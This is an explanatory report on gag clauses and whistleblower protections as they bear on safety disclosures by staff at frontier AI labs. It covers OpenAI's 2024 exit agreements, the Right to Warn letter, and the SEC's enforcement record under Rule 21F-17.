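# What limits on employment gag clauses imply for safety disclosures at frontier AI labs

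## Gag clauses at AI labs and the ways a law can limit them

A gag clause is a contract term that restricts what a worker may say. Employers put these clauses in the agreements people sign when they take a job, leave it or settle a dispute, usually to protect ordinary business secrets. The clauses raise a harder problem at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Staff there may be the first to learn that a model poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a danger of mass casualties or very large damage, and a gag clause can stop them from telling anyone who might act on it.

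Lawmakers have limited gag clauses piecemeal. In the United States, securities regulation has restricted them since 2011, legislatures added limits after the #MeToo movement, and labour law protects some talk about working conditions. A few recent statutes deal specifically with AI developers. These laws differ in whom they protect and how they affect the contract. A case involving OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made gag clauses a public issue in the AI industry.

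### The OpenAI exit papers

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise not to criticise it for the rest of their lives. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then violated the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the company shares or units they had already earned. Piper put its likely value in the millions of dollars.

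The documents themselves soon became public. OpenAI (2024) had sent one departing employee an exit letter together with a contract headed "General Release". The letter gave the employee 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose the vested units, but the release lapsed if the employee did not sign it within seven. In exchange the employee kept the units that had already vested and got no other payment. The employee's side of the bargain was much longer:

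- Under paragraph 12 the employee would never disclose "proprietary information" without written consent from the chief operating officer. This is a confidentiality clause, often called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA: a promise not to reveal the employer's non-public information. OpenAI's version reached well past trade secrets, to "policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies".
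- Under paragraph 14 the employee would make no disparaging or derogatory statements to third parties in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. This is a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the employer, even from public facts. It also covered the company's officers and equity holders, and it had no exception for statements that were true.
- Under paragraph 10 the employee would keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. If one of those people talked, the employee was liable.
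- Under paragraph 11 an employee who broke these promises owed OpenAI all the damages it might suffer plus its legal fees, and could lose the equity as well.
- Under paragraph 6 the employee dropped any existing legal claims against the company, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing, so far as the law allowed.

The release also contained carve-outs, which exempt certain disclosures. Paragraph 5 let the employee file charges with any state or federal agency, or give information to a "claim, hearing or investigation" before one. The wording does not make clear whether this covers an unprompted tip made before any investigation exists. Paragraph 20 preserved communication with agencies more plainly, but only as an exception to the duty to take disputes to arbitration. Both paragraphs had the employee give up money that might come out of such a proceeding. A promise to forgo whatever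 a government whistleblower programme might pay is called an award waiver, and a cautious reader could take paragraph 5 for one. Paragraph 10 let the employee speak about sexual harassment or abuse, but the release had no equivalent exemption for speaking about a dangerous model.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign. TIME reported that about $2 million in equity was at stake; *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the figure as nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He did not yet know what he might want to say about the company, but he wanted to remain free to say it.

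Most former OpenAI staff seem to have signed the non-disparagement agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post, gives an incomplete list of former staff and estimates that over 500 may have signed. Some had gone on to jobs in AI policy or safety evaluation. The post raises the concern that outsiders would mistake their silence for a lack of criticism, since the agreement also stopped them from mentioning that they had signed it.

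OpenAI retreated within a week. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised and wrote that he had not known about the threat to equity, although Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* relayed a Vox report that he and other executives had signed documents containing such provisions. On 23 May the company told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not cancel them, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also dropped the non-disparagement language from those papers and released former staff from existing non-disparagement promises, unless OpenAI had made the same promise to them.

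Former employees compared their release emails in the comments under the LessWrong post, and the wording varied. In one email, OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreement. In another, it released the recipient only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions. A former employee working at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, doubted that such an email was legally binding, because the contract allowed changes only in a document signed by both parties. Another former employee hesitated to announce the release because the duty to keep the agreement secret still seemed to apply, and spoke only after getting permission from OpenAI's HR department.

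Piper replied to these doubts in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. About half a dozen former employees Piper spoke to before the release had all since confirmed that they were free, as had many others. People who signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email but could get a release by asking. This is decent evidence that OpenAI kept its word to nearly everyone without a mutual agreement.

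OpenAI also had power over former staff because it controlled share sales. Employees of a private company can usually turn equity into cash only when the company organises a sale, known as a tender offer. In at least two earlier offers, OpenAI capped sales at $2 million for former employees and $10 million for current ones (Newsio, 2024). It also reserved the right to buy back anyone's units at fair market value, at its "sole and absolute discretion". In June 2024 it walked back the buy-back provision and told employees that current and former staff could take part in sales equally (Fortune, 2024).

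All of these concessions were voluntary. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had allowed it to propose the terms, so any frontier lab could propose similar ones. The exit papers prompted a whistleblower complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and a letter to the company from Senator Chuck Grassley. In November 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in London were also objecting to restrictions at their company, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026).

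### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter. Six of the OpenAI signatories, including four who still worked there, stayed anonymous. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) argued that labs know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to share this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. According to the letter, employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the company.

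Their central legal point was that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. An employee who believes a model could help kill thousands of people may be unable to name any law that the lab is breaking. The signatories asked the labs for four commitments:

1. To make or enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risk-related concerns, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
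2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

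The fourth request went furthest, though the signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should use it first. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI responded to the letter by agreeing that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointing to its anonymous integrity hotline. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was more sceptical and noted how few details the signatories had offered. Outsiders can't easily tell why, because people under a broad NDA would have to leave out even damning details, and people with nothing specific to report could have written the same letter.

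OpenAI's rules have since moved closer to what the letter asked for. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, asks staff to raise good-faith "AI Safety Concerns" that ordinary discussion has not resolved. On its page about the policy, OpenAI says it prohibits retaliation against people who raise issues and protects their right to make "protected disclosures". A protected disclosure is one that a law shields from punishment, so the strength of that last assurance depends on the law.

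### Secrets and criticism

People often call the whole OpenAI agreement an "NDA", which obscures the difference between two of its restrictions. A confidentiality clause covers facts an employee learned inside the company, even if the employee reports them in neutral or flattering terms. A non-disparagement clause restricts criticism of the company, so an employee can break it by commenting critically on a newspaper article.

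The METR employee wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post that any criticism based on something a person saw inside a lab already breaches the confidentiality agreement, so the non-disparagement clause adds a restriction only when the criticism rests on public information. Kokotajlo, for example, kept the right to criticise OpenAI by refusing the exit papers, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. The May 2024 release likewise allowed everyone else to give their opinion of OpenAI, but did not allow them to publish its test results.

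Interpretations differ on how far the ban on criticism reached. Bullock and Arnold read it as covering criticism based on publicly known facts. The METR employee assumed when signing that it could not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and later received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. The text better supports Bullock and Arnold's reading, because paragraph 14 contains no exception for truth or fairness. The legal advice may also be right, since a clause can forbid something that a court would not punish.

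### What a law can do to a clause

Legislators have several tools for dealing with a gag clause, and each acts at a different point.

The most familiar way to limit a gag clause is to make it void, so that no court will enforce it and an employee sued for breach has a complete defence. But the lab can keep the clause in its contracts, and employees who do not know the law, or cannot afford to test it, may keep obeying it. Bullock and Arnold note that the threat of a lawsuit can discourage a whistleblower even when the suit would fail. Voiding one clause also need not affect the rest of the contract. Under paragraph 18 of the OpenAI release, for example, the other terms would stand if a court struck one out.

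A law can go beyond voiding a gag clause and prohibit it, making it an offence to include or use the clause even if the company never enforces it. Sayidali and colleagues use an SEC rule as their model. Under that rule, imposing a silencing agreement is a violation even if it silences no one. Prohibition matters most when employees stay silent. An employee who obeys a void clause never gets sued, so no court has occasion to declare it void, but a regulator enforcing a prohibition can act on the contract alone.

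A law can also regulate the wording of a gag clause. It leaves the clause in force for most purposes but requires the employer to add an exception or give staff a separate notice of their rights. Either can inform employees while they are still deciding whether to speak, provided they can understand the text. OpenAI's paragraph 14 preserved protected rights "to the extent that such rights cannot be waived by agreement", which helps only readers who already know which rights those are.

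Finally, a law can ban retaliation, meaning firing, demoting, suing or otherwise punishing someone for a disclosure. Such a ban restricts what the employer can do after the employee speaks, but it may leave the contract unchanged. Equally, an employee whose NDA is void can still be fired for talking unless another rule forbids it, so drafters often combine protections. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, for instance, would ban retaliation and make any contractual waiver of its protections unenforceable.

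### Five questions to ask of any limit

Laws on gag clauses tend to sound broader in summary than they are in operation. Five questions bring out the differences:

1. Whom does it cover? A law for employees may leave out former staff, contractors or outside testers. Sayidali and colleagues object that the AI bills before Congress reach only people whom a company pays, although unpaid researchers do some of the testing.
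2. What must the disclosure be about? Many statutes require a suspected violation of law. A smaller number protect reports of danger as such, and those set different thresholds for how grave the danger must be.
3. Who may receive it? Government agencies and internal channels are the usual answer. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Bullock and Arnold describe it, would not protect disclosures to the media or to watchdog groups.
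4. What happens to the clause? The law may void it, prohibit it, require a carve-out in it or leave it alone.
5. Who enforces the limit? A regulator can act without any employee coming forward. If enforcement falls to the employee, the forum and the cost matter a great deal. The OpenAI release sent disputes to private arbitration in San Francisco, with the two sides splitting the arbitration costs and the loser generally paying the winner's legal fees.

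### Five example disclosures

The answers are easier to compare against fixed cases. Imagine a frontier lab whose staff have come to fear that a model could cause a catastrophe, and five ways in which one of them might speak:

- A: an employee tells the securities regulator that the company misled investors about its safety testing.
- B: an employee tells another government agency that tests show a mass-casualty danger, though the company has broken no law.
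- C: an employee gives those test results to an outside safety evaluator.
- D: a former employee gives them to a journalist.
- E: a former employee criticises the company's safety culture, using only public facts.

Disclosure A reports a legal violation to the agency responsible for it, which is the kind of report existing whistleblower law handles best. Disclosure B also goes to the government but involves no violation, which is the situation the Right to Warn signatories had in mind. Bullock and Arnold describe a similar case, in which an internal evaluation finds that a new model can, with some effort, be made to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and it misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal, and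 they doubt that an employee fired for reporting it to an agency would have any recourse under the law as it stood in mid-2025. Their case differs slightly from B because the company also misleads the public. If it misled investors as well, the employee might be able to present the report as one of a legal violation, as in A.

In C the information goes to a private party, but one with expertise that may be able to judge the results better than an agency could. The Right to Warn signatories wanted a channel of this kind. In D the same results go to someone whose job is to publish them. The company's interest in secrecy is strongest here, because detailed results could help a competitor or an attacker. E involves no secrets.

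Suppose that all five speakers had signed the 2024 OpenAI release. The agency carve-out in paragraph 5 would give A and B the same limited contractual protection, because it applied to any state or federal agency and did not depend on a violation of law. Their positions would differ if the lab then fired them both and only A could cite a statute that forbade it. C and D would breach the confidentiality clause, because the release had no exception for disclosures to an evaluator or a reporter, however serious the danger. E's disclosure would breach only the non-disparagement clause, and it is the only one of the five that OpenAI's retreat in May 2024 clearly made safer.

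## The SEC's ban on impeding whistleblowers and its enforcement record

The SEC, which regulates US securities markets and received the complaint about OpenAI's exit papers, can punish a company for what it writes in a contract. Its Rule 21F-17(a), which Sayidali and colleagues take as their model of a prohibition, bans gag clauses that impede reports to SEC staff. The SEC brought its first case over such a clause in 2015 and had brought at least 35 cases under the rule by May 2026. There are enough cases to see how a prohibition works in practice, though it is much easier to find out what happened to the contracts than whether more people spoke up.

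### What the rule forbids

In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which added Section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act. The section rewards people for reporting securities violations and bans retaliation against them. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), someone who voluntarily provides original information can receive 10% to 30% of the money the agency collects, if the information leads to a successful case with sanctions over $1 million. The SEC (2011) adopted 17 rules to implement the section, which took effect on 12 August 2011. The last of these is Rule 21F-17.

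The rule appears in the Code of Federal Regulations under the title *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. Paragraph (a) provides that nobody may "take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, "including enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement". It makes an exception for certain agreements about a lawyer's representation of a client. If an employee has contacted SEC staff, paragraph (b) lets the staff talk to that employee without first getting the consent of the company's lawyers.

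Much of the SEC's case law depends on the word "including". Enforcing a gag clause is one example of impeding a person, so getting an employee to sign one can be another. *Whistleblower Protections* (2024), a guide for potential whistleblowers by staff of the SEC's whistleblower office, takes this view. It says that an action to impede a report may break the rule even if it fails, because it undermines the purpose of encouraging reports. The guide gives only the staff's opinion, but the SEC's commissioners have repeatedly approved settlements based on the same reasoning.

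The phrase "any action" covers much more than contracts. Restrictive wording in a code of conduct, compliance manual or training material can violate the rule, and so can behaviour that involves no document. The SEC brought one case against a company president who threatened to fire employees for speaking to SEC investigators. It brought another against David Hansen, a company co-founder who removed an employee's access to the company's computer systems after the employee complained that the company was overstating its number of paying customers.

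The ban also applies to people who are not employers. In *SEC v. Collector's Coffee* (2019), the defendants offered to return investors' money only if the investors promised not to report them to law enforcement, and then sued two investors they suspected of breaking that promise.

The rule is narrow in other ways. It protects only direct communication with the SEC about a possible securities violation. A contract could forbid an employee to speak to an outside evaluator or a journalist and still comply, so among the five example disclosures only A plainly qualifies. Only the SEC can bring a case under the rule, so an employee who has signed a prohibited clause can send the agency a copy as a tip but can't sue. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue under a different part of Dodd-Frank, but only if they reported to the SEC in writing before the retaliation.

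### The wording the SEC has punished

The first case concerned KBR, an engineering and construction company. When KBR interviewed employees during internal investigations, it had them sign a statement that they would not discuss the interview "without the prior authorization of the Law Department". KBR could fire employees who did so without permission. WilmerHale's *SEC Applies Whistleblower Interference Rule to Corporate Confidentiality Requirement* points out that KBR had used the statement since long before Dodd-Frank, and that the SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from reporting. The SEC (2015) still charged KBR, and Andrew Ceresney, the SEC's director of enforcement, said that KBR had "potentially discouraged employees from reporting securities violations to us".

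A pre-approval clause like KBR's can discourage a report without forbidding it, because the employee has to tell the company's lawyers about the plan to speak, and those lawyers may be defending the conduct in question. A duty to notify the company has a similar effect. In 2022 the SEC charged the Brink's Company over a clause that required either notice or approval.

Award waivers, by contrast, leave employees free to speak and take away only the money. Foot Locker, the shoe retailer, included one in the separation agreements it offered departing staff in exchange for severance pay. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) reproduces the clause. Under it, employees could file charges with government agencies, including the SEC, and take part in investigations, but they agreed that they were "waiving the right to receive any award of monetary or other benefits" from any such proceeding.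 About 148 people signed between July 2020 and June 2024, including senior executives and finance and legal staff, who would be well placed to notice a securities violation.

The SEC considers a waiver of this kind an impediment to reporting because Congress chose to use money to encourage people to come forward. In the year to September 2024, the agency awarded over $255 million to 47 people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people since the programme began. The average over the whole programme is about $5 million each, but a few huge awards raise that figure, and the great majority of tips earn nothing. An employee who has strong evidence but expects never to work in the industry again could reasonably decide to report only if an award is possible. The SEC began punishing award waivers in August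 2016, with cases against BlueLinx Holdings and Health Net.

From 2011 to 2022, the commercial real estate firm CBRE required departing employees to attest that they had filed no complaint against it with any federal agency. The SEC (2023) found that CBRE had made separation pay conditional on signing. The clause did not forbid reporting, but employees who had already gone to the SEC had to lie or give up the money, and refusing to sign might itself reveal that they had reported. CBRE later added a carve-out for future reports to agencies, but this did not fix the problem, because employees still had to declare that they had not already reported.

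The law firm Davis Polk (2023) described the provision as found in many separation agreements and put CBRE's penalty at $375,000. GQG Partners, an investment adviser, went further by having a former employee affirm in a settlement that they had reported nothing to government agencies and promise to withdraw any statement that might support an investigation. It also had 12 job candidates sign NDAs that barred them from volunteering information about the firm to the government. GQG paid a $500,000 penalty in 2024.

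The SEC's case against Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company in Nebraska, mattered because Monolith was privately held, which the SEC (2023) emphasised in its announcement. According to NYU's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company*, Monolith was the first private company other than a broker or investment adviser to face charges under the rule. Its separation agreements contained an ordinary award waiver, which 22 former employees signed between February 2020 and March 2023. It paid $225,000. Private companies also sell securities to investors and can mislead them, so a frontier lab is not exempt from the rule just because its shares are not publicly traded.

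### Carve-outs that fail

Monolith's agreement also stated that nothing in it was intended to limit the employee's right to report, which *Think Because You Are a Private Company*, a 2023 law-firm alert, calls "seemingly standard whistleblower language". Foot Locker's agreement had a similar statement. A general assurance like this does not make a contract compliant if another clause restricts the right to report.

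The SEC has found several versions of this fault:

- Activision Blizzard, the video game company, told departing employees that nothing prevented them from reporting to an agency, but required them to notify the company if an agency asked them for information about a complaint.
- Guggenheim Securities allowed reports to the government in its code of conduct. Its compliance manual and training material prohibited employees from contacting any regulator without approval from the legal or compliance department. The manual also provided that where two policies conflicted, the stricter one applied.
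- J.P. Morgan Securities allowed clients who settled with it to answer the SEC's questions but not to contact the agency on their own initiative.

The J.P. Morgan carve-out did not cover people who know something the regulator has not yet asked about. These people matter most to a whistleblower programme. Of the 47 people who received awards in the year to September 2024, 27 had caused the SEC to open an investigation or examination. Paragraph 5 of OpenAI's 2024 release raised a similar doubt about whether such people were covered.

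A company drafting a contract should check that no other clause or company policy contradicts the carve-out. Employees are in a harder position, because the Guggenheim documents would have misled even someone who read all of them carefully. They did give employees permission, but the manual overrode it.

### The record since 2015

The SEC's guide lists 34 cases of impeding reports between April 2015 and January 2025. The agency brought the KBR case in 2015, six cases in 2016, three in 2017 and only six over the next five years. The pace then rose to five cases in 2023 and twelve in 2024, before the agency's leadership changed in 2025.

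Many of the cases also involved other misconduct, which makes total penalties misleading. Activision's $35 million penalty in 2023 also covered its failure to maintain proper controls for handling complaints of workplace misconduct. The investment firm Two Sigma paid $90 million in January 2025, but the SEC's main charge was that it had failed to fix known weaknesses in its investment models. The table includes only penalties that companies paid solely for impeding reports.

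| Year | Cases | Penalties for impeding reports alone | Largest such penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | $10.6 million | D.E. Shaw, $10 million |
| 2024 | 12 | $21.8 million | J.P. Morgan Securities, $18 million |
| 2025 | 1 | None that can be separated out | None |
| 2026 | 1 | $148,000 | Foot Locker, $148,000 |

D.E. Shaw, another investment firm, had used prohibited clauses in employment agreements. Compliance Week's *SEC crackdown on whistleblower violations a warning on employment contracts* reported that D.E. Shaw's penalty was then the largest ever for breaking the rule. J.P. Morgan received a larger one within four months. That case is sometimes a poor guide for employers because it concerned hundreds of advisory clients and brokerage customers who had settled disputes with the firm. Nationwide Planning and two affiliated firms used agreements similar to J.P. Morgan's with 11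 retail clients and paid a combined $240,000.

The largest group of employment cases came on 9 September 2024, when the SEC announced settlements with seven public companies. All seven had, among other things, made employees waive whistleblower awards. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep* lists employment, retention, severance and settlement agreements among the documents at issue, so the problem extended beyond exit papers. Penalties ranged from $19,500 for Smart for Life to $1,386,000 for Acadia Healthcare and totaled just over $3 million. The SEC did not find that any of the companies had enforced the clauses or that any employee had stayed silent because of them.

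Foot Locker's settlement, on 22 May 2026, was the first under the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, and was mildly surprising. In April the SEC (2026) had criticised its previous leadership for pursuing headlines and large numbers of cases. It said that 95 record-keeping actions and some cases about crypto firms and securities dealers had identified no direct harm to investors. The law firm Pillsbury observed that Foot Locker's case also involved no apparent fraud or investor harm, and the company had cooperated.

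The Foot Locker order shows that the SEC's new leadership regards the rule as valid and is willing to use it. But it is one small case, and Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) goes too far in treating it as a sign of clear continuity. The SEC had announced no gag-clause case for sixteen months before it, and Foot Locker still appears to be the only one under Atkins as of early December 2026. The agency's whistleblower office called fiscal year 2024 a "blockbuster year" for these cases, but its next annual report did not mention them. Some of the drop reflects a general decline in enforcement. The SEC filed 583 actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2024, compared with 348 in fiscal year 2026 (SEC, 2026).

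### How much a prohibited clause costs

Foot Locker's penalty comes to about $1,000 per agreement. The SEC did not explain in its order how it set the amount, and the rate differs in other cases. Monolith paid roughly $10,000 per agreement. CBRE, which notified more than 800 former employees about its clause, paid less than $470 for each person notified.

The differences are even larger relative to company size. Monolith had 236 employees, so its penalty came to about $950 per employee. CBRE had more than 100,000 and paid less than $4 per employee. A penalty that small would hardly affect a company of CBRE's size, although the legal fees and publicity might.

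The SEC imposes much larger penalties for other violations. Its penalties for impeding reports alone came to about 1% of the $2.1 billion in civil penalties it obtained in fiscal year 2024 (SEC, 2024). In the same year it collected more than $600 million from over 70 firms that had failed to keep proper records, many of which had let staff discuss business on unapproved messaging channels. Every company in the September 2024 sweep paid less than the roughly $2 million that Kokotajlo risked losing at OpenAI.

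The law firm Freshfields, in *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026), warns that the case is easy to underestimate because it looks modest. The warning has some merit, because an award waiver is worth little to a company that has done nothing wrong and is easy to delete, so even a small penalty gives such a company a reason to remove it. But for a company hiding a serious fraud, a penalty of a few hundred thousand dollars is trivial if the clause has any chance of keeping a well-informed employee quiet. The SEC's usual penalties are therefore likely to work better on companies that copied an old template without thinking than on those whose employees have the most to report.

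Small penalties may also discourage people from reporting the clauses themselves. The SEC pays awards only when sanctions in a case exceed $1 million, and among the seven companies in the 2024 sweep, only Acadia Healthcare paid more than that. An employee who reported only a clause like Foot Locker's could normally expect no award. Foot Locker's penalty went to the US Treasury, and none to the people who had signed the clause.

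### Whether companies changed their contracts

When the SEC announced the KBR case, the head of its whistleblower office, Sean McKessy, urged other employers to review and amend both existing and historical agreements (*Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements*, 2015). Later orders suggest that many did not do so. CBRE kept using its statement about past complaints for another seven years. Monolith and Foot Locker were both using award waivers in 2020, four years after the SEC had penalised BlueLinx and Health Net for theirs. Seven public companies were still vulnerable to the same charge in 2024.

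The SEC seems to have reached a similar conclusion. Whistleblower Network News' *Recent SEC Enforcement Put Pressure on Companies to Not Stifle Whistleblowing*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the SEC found its 2016 and 2017 cases had not reduced the number of contracts that broke the rule. Gurbir Grewal, then its director of enforcement, said this was why the agency had started a new round of cases, and that the future of that round would depend on "whether folks change behavior". This is a second-hand report of an internal finding, and it does not explain how the SEC counted the contracts. But the finding is more credible because the SEC had little reason to make its earlier work look ineffective.

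Companies that faced enforcement changed their wording. KBR rewrote its statement to make clear that employees could report to the SEC. Within about a month of learning of the investigation into it, CBRE revised all its general releases in the United States and began auditing about 300 templates that its affiliates used in 54 countries, according to The Texas Lawbook.

There is some evidence that the larger penalties of 2023 and 2024 influenced other companies. Foot Locker began removing its award waiver in March 2024, two months after J.P. Morgan's $18 million settlement and before SEC staff had contacted it. The order does not give Foot Locker's reason, but the change is consistent with concern about other companies' penalties. Foot Locker used several templates and failed to update them all, so some employees signed the old clause as late as June. In *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker*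 (2026), the law firm Debevoise advised its clients to make sure that earlier versions of their documents are no longer in use. Such advice is probably one of the main ways a single settlement changes contracts at other companies.

It is hard to tell how far the change has spread, because the orders describe only companies that the SEC caught. A rise in cases may mean that more contracts break the rule or only that more officials are looking for violations. A proper test would compare how often prohibited clauses appear in samples of contracts from before and after the enforcement wave. Some of those contracts are available, because public companies file some of their executives' separation agreements with the SEC. A law-review article by Moberly measured how common confidentiality provisions were in a broad set of settlement agreements. Its figure is a useful starting point but can't show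 by itself whether the rule made such clauses less common.

New templates also don't help people who signed the old ones. CBRE addressed this by notifying more than 800 former employees. The order against Foot Locker requires the company to obey the rule in future and pay the penalty, but it does not require the company to tell the 148 signatories that they can collect an award, so some of them may still believe the waiver binds them.

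### Whether more people spoke

If the rule works as Congress and the SEC intended, removing gag clauses from contracts should lead to more tips. Business Law Today's *Don't Blow It* reports that the SEC received 4,218 tips in fiscal year 2016, over 40% more than in 2012, and by 2025 it was receiving about 27,000 a year. The recent totals are badly distorted, though, because two individuals have been sending thousands of tips each year.

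| Fiscal year | All tips | From the two individuals | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,000 |
| 2024 | About 24,980 | Over 14,000 | About 11,000 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |

Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* used the first two rows to argue that the programme was levelling off. The third row now suggests otherwise, because tips, excluding those from the two prolific senders, rose by more than a third in the year after the September 2024 sweep.

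It is unclear whether the sweep caused this rise, because the SEC does not report how many tips came from people who had signed a gag clause, or even how many came from employees. In fiscal year 2025 the two largest categories were market manipulation and offering fraud, which traders and cheated investors can report as well as insiders. Tips about corporate disclosures and finances, which employees probably know most about, rose from 8% of the total to 11%. But the senders chose the categories, and in 2024 at least, the shares included the tips from the two individuals. News of multimillion-dollar awards could also have encouraged tips from people who had never signed a restrictive contract.

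Insiders are valuable to the SEC when they come forward. They made up about 62% of award recipients in fiscal year 2024. Removing an obstacle to their reporting could therefore plausibly improve enforcement, but this figure doesn't show that the rule removed much of an obstacle. CBRE's notice would have made a good test. The SEC could estimate directly how much silence the clause had caused by comparing how many of those former employees contacted it before and after they learned that they were free to do so. The result might well be close to zero at a company with little to report, and more informative at one where investigators later found fraud.

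There is fairly good evidence that the rule changed the wording used by the companies charged, and suggestive evidence that it changed other companies' wording after 2023. The evidence that it got more people to speak is weak. Showing that it reduced securities fraud would require more than a rise in useful tips, since investigators would also have to act on them and other companies would have to take notice.

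### Punishing words that silenced no one

Critics think the SEC is punishing companies merely for careless drafting. In *Overblown?* (2022), Holland & Knight described the SEC's enforcement as aggressive and noted that the agency had not alleged that KBR had deterred anyone. National Law Review's *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases* asked whether the SEC had exceeded its authority.

The objection concerns the rule's wording as well as fairness. The rule forbids action "to impede" communication, and in ordinary speech, impeding people means making it harder for them to do something. If nobody read the clause, or everybody who read it ignored it, it is not obvious that it made anything harder. Award waivers fit the ordinary meaning least well. Foot Locker's former employees could have called the SEC on the day they signed, and their agreement stated that they could. Companies also tend to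 settle these cases, which is rational when the penalty is small and a trial would be expensive, so the SEC often applies its broad reading without having to defend it before a judge.

The SEC's defenders can reply that an effective gag clause would produce the same lack of evidence as a harmless one, because an employee who obeys it doesn't contact the agency, which then never learns there was anything to report. If the SEC had to find a silenced employee before it could act, it could punish only clauses that had at least partly failed. The SEC avoids this problem by judging a clause by its wording.

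This reply is convincing for KBR's pre-approval requirement and CBRE's statement about past complaints. Both would discourage a sensible employee who believed what the contract said, and each company could have achieved its purpose while including a proper exception for the SEC. The reply is a little weaker for award waivers, because people sometimes report wrongdoing without expecting any money. But the SEC only needs to show that some employees care about the award, and Congress set up the programme on the assumption that some do.

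The drawback of this reply is that a company cannot prove its clause did no harm if a lack of silenced employees does not count as evidence. That is a good reason to keep penalties low where there is no sign of pressure on anyone, and to raise them when a company threatens or sues people who talk. The SEC's penalties follow this pattern only loosely. Foot Locker, which had started to fix its contracts on its own, received a light penalty. Monolith paid ten times as much per agreement, although, as far as the SEC's announcement shows, it had not enforced its agreements against anyone either.

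## When a catastrophic-risk concern is also a securities violation

Rule 21F-17 protects people who tell the SEC about a possible securities violation. Building a dangerous model is not in itself a violation, but if a lab has given investors a false account of how it tested the model, an employee may be able to report the same facts as fraud. Whether the rule can protect warnings about catastrophic risk therefore depends mostly on what the lab has told its investors. In 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to apply the rule to OpenAI.

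### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's contracts, and on 1 July 2024 their lawyers followed it with a letter to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler. A press release from their law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists four alleged faults:

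1. The non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
2. Employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
3. Employees had to keep the agreements secret, although the agreements themselves broke securities law.
4. Employees had to waive whistleblower awards.

OpenAI's exit release, which leaked in May 2024, contains language that plausibly matches each allegation. The second and fourth look strongest because the SEC had already punished KBR for a pre-approval clause and several other companies for making employees waive whistleblower awards. OpenAI could reply that the release also let employees go to any government agency, but the SEC punished Monolith despite a similar assurance.

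The lawyers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained an NDA, fine the company for the improper ones and make it tell past and current staff about their rights. *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024) says the complaint also sought an investigation of any misconduct that the agreements might have deterred employees from disclosing.

The Washington Post first reported the letter on 13 July, after obtaining it from a congressional source. Whistleblowers had also given a copy to Senator Grassley's office, which shared it with the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

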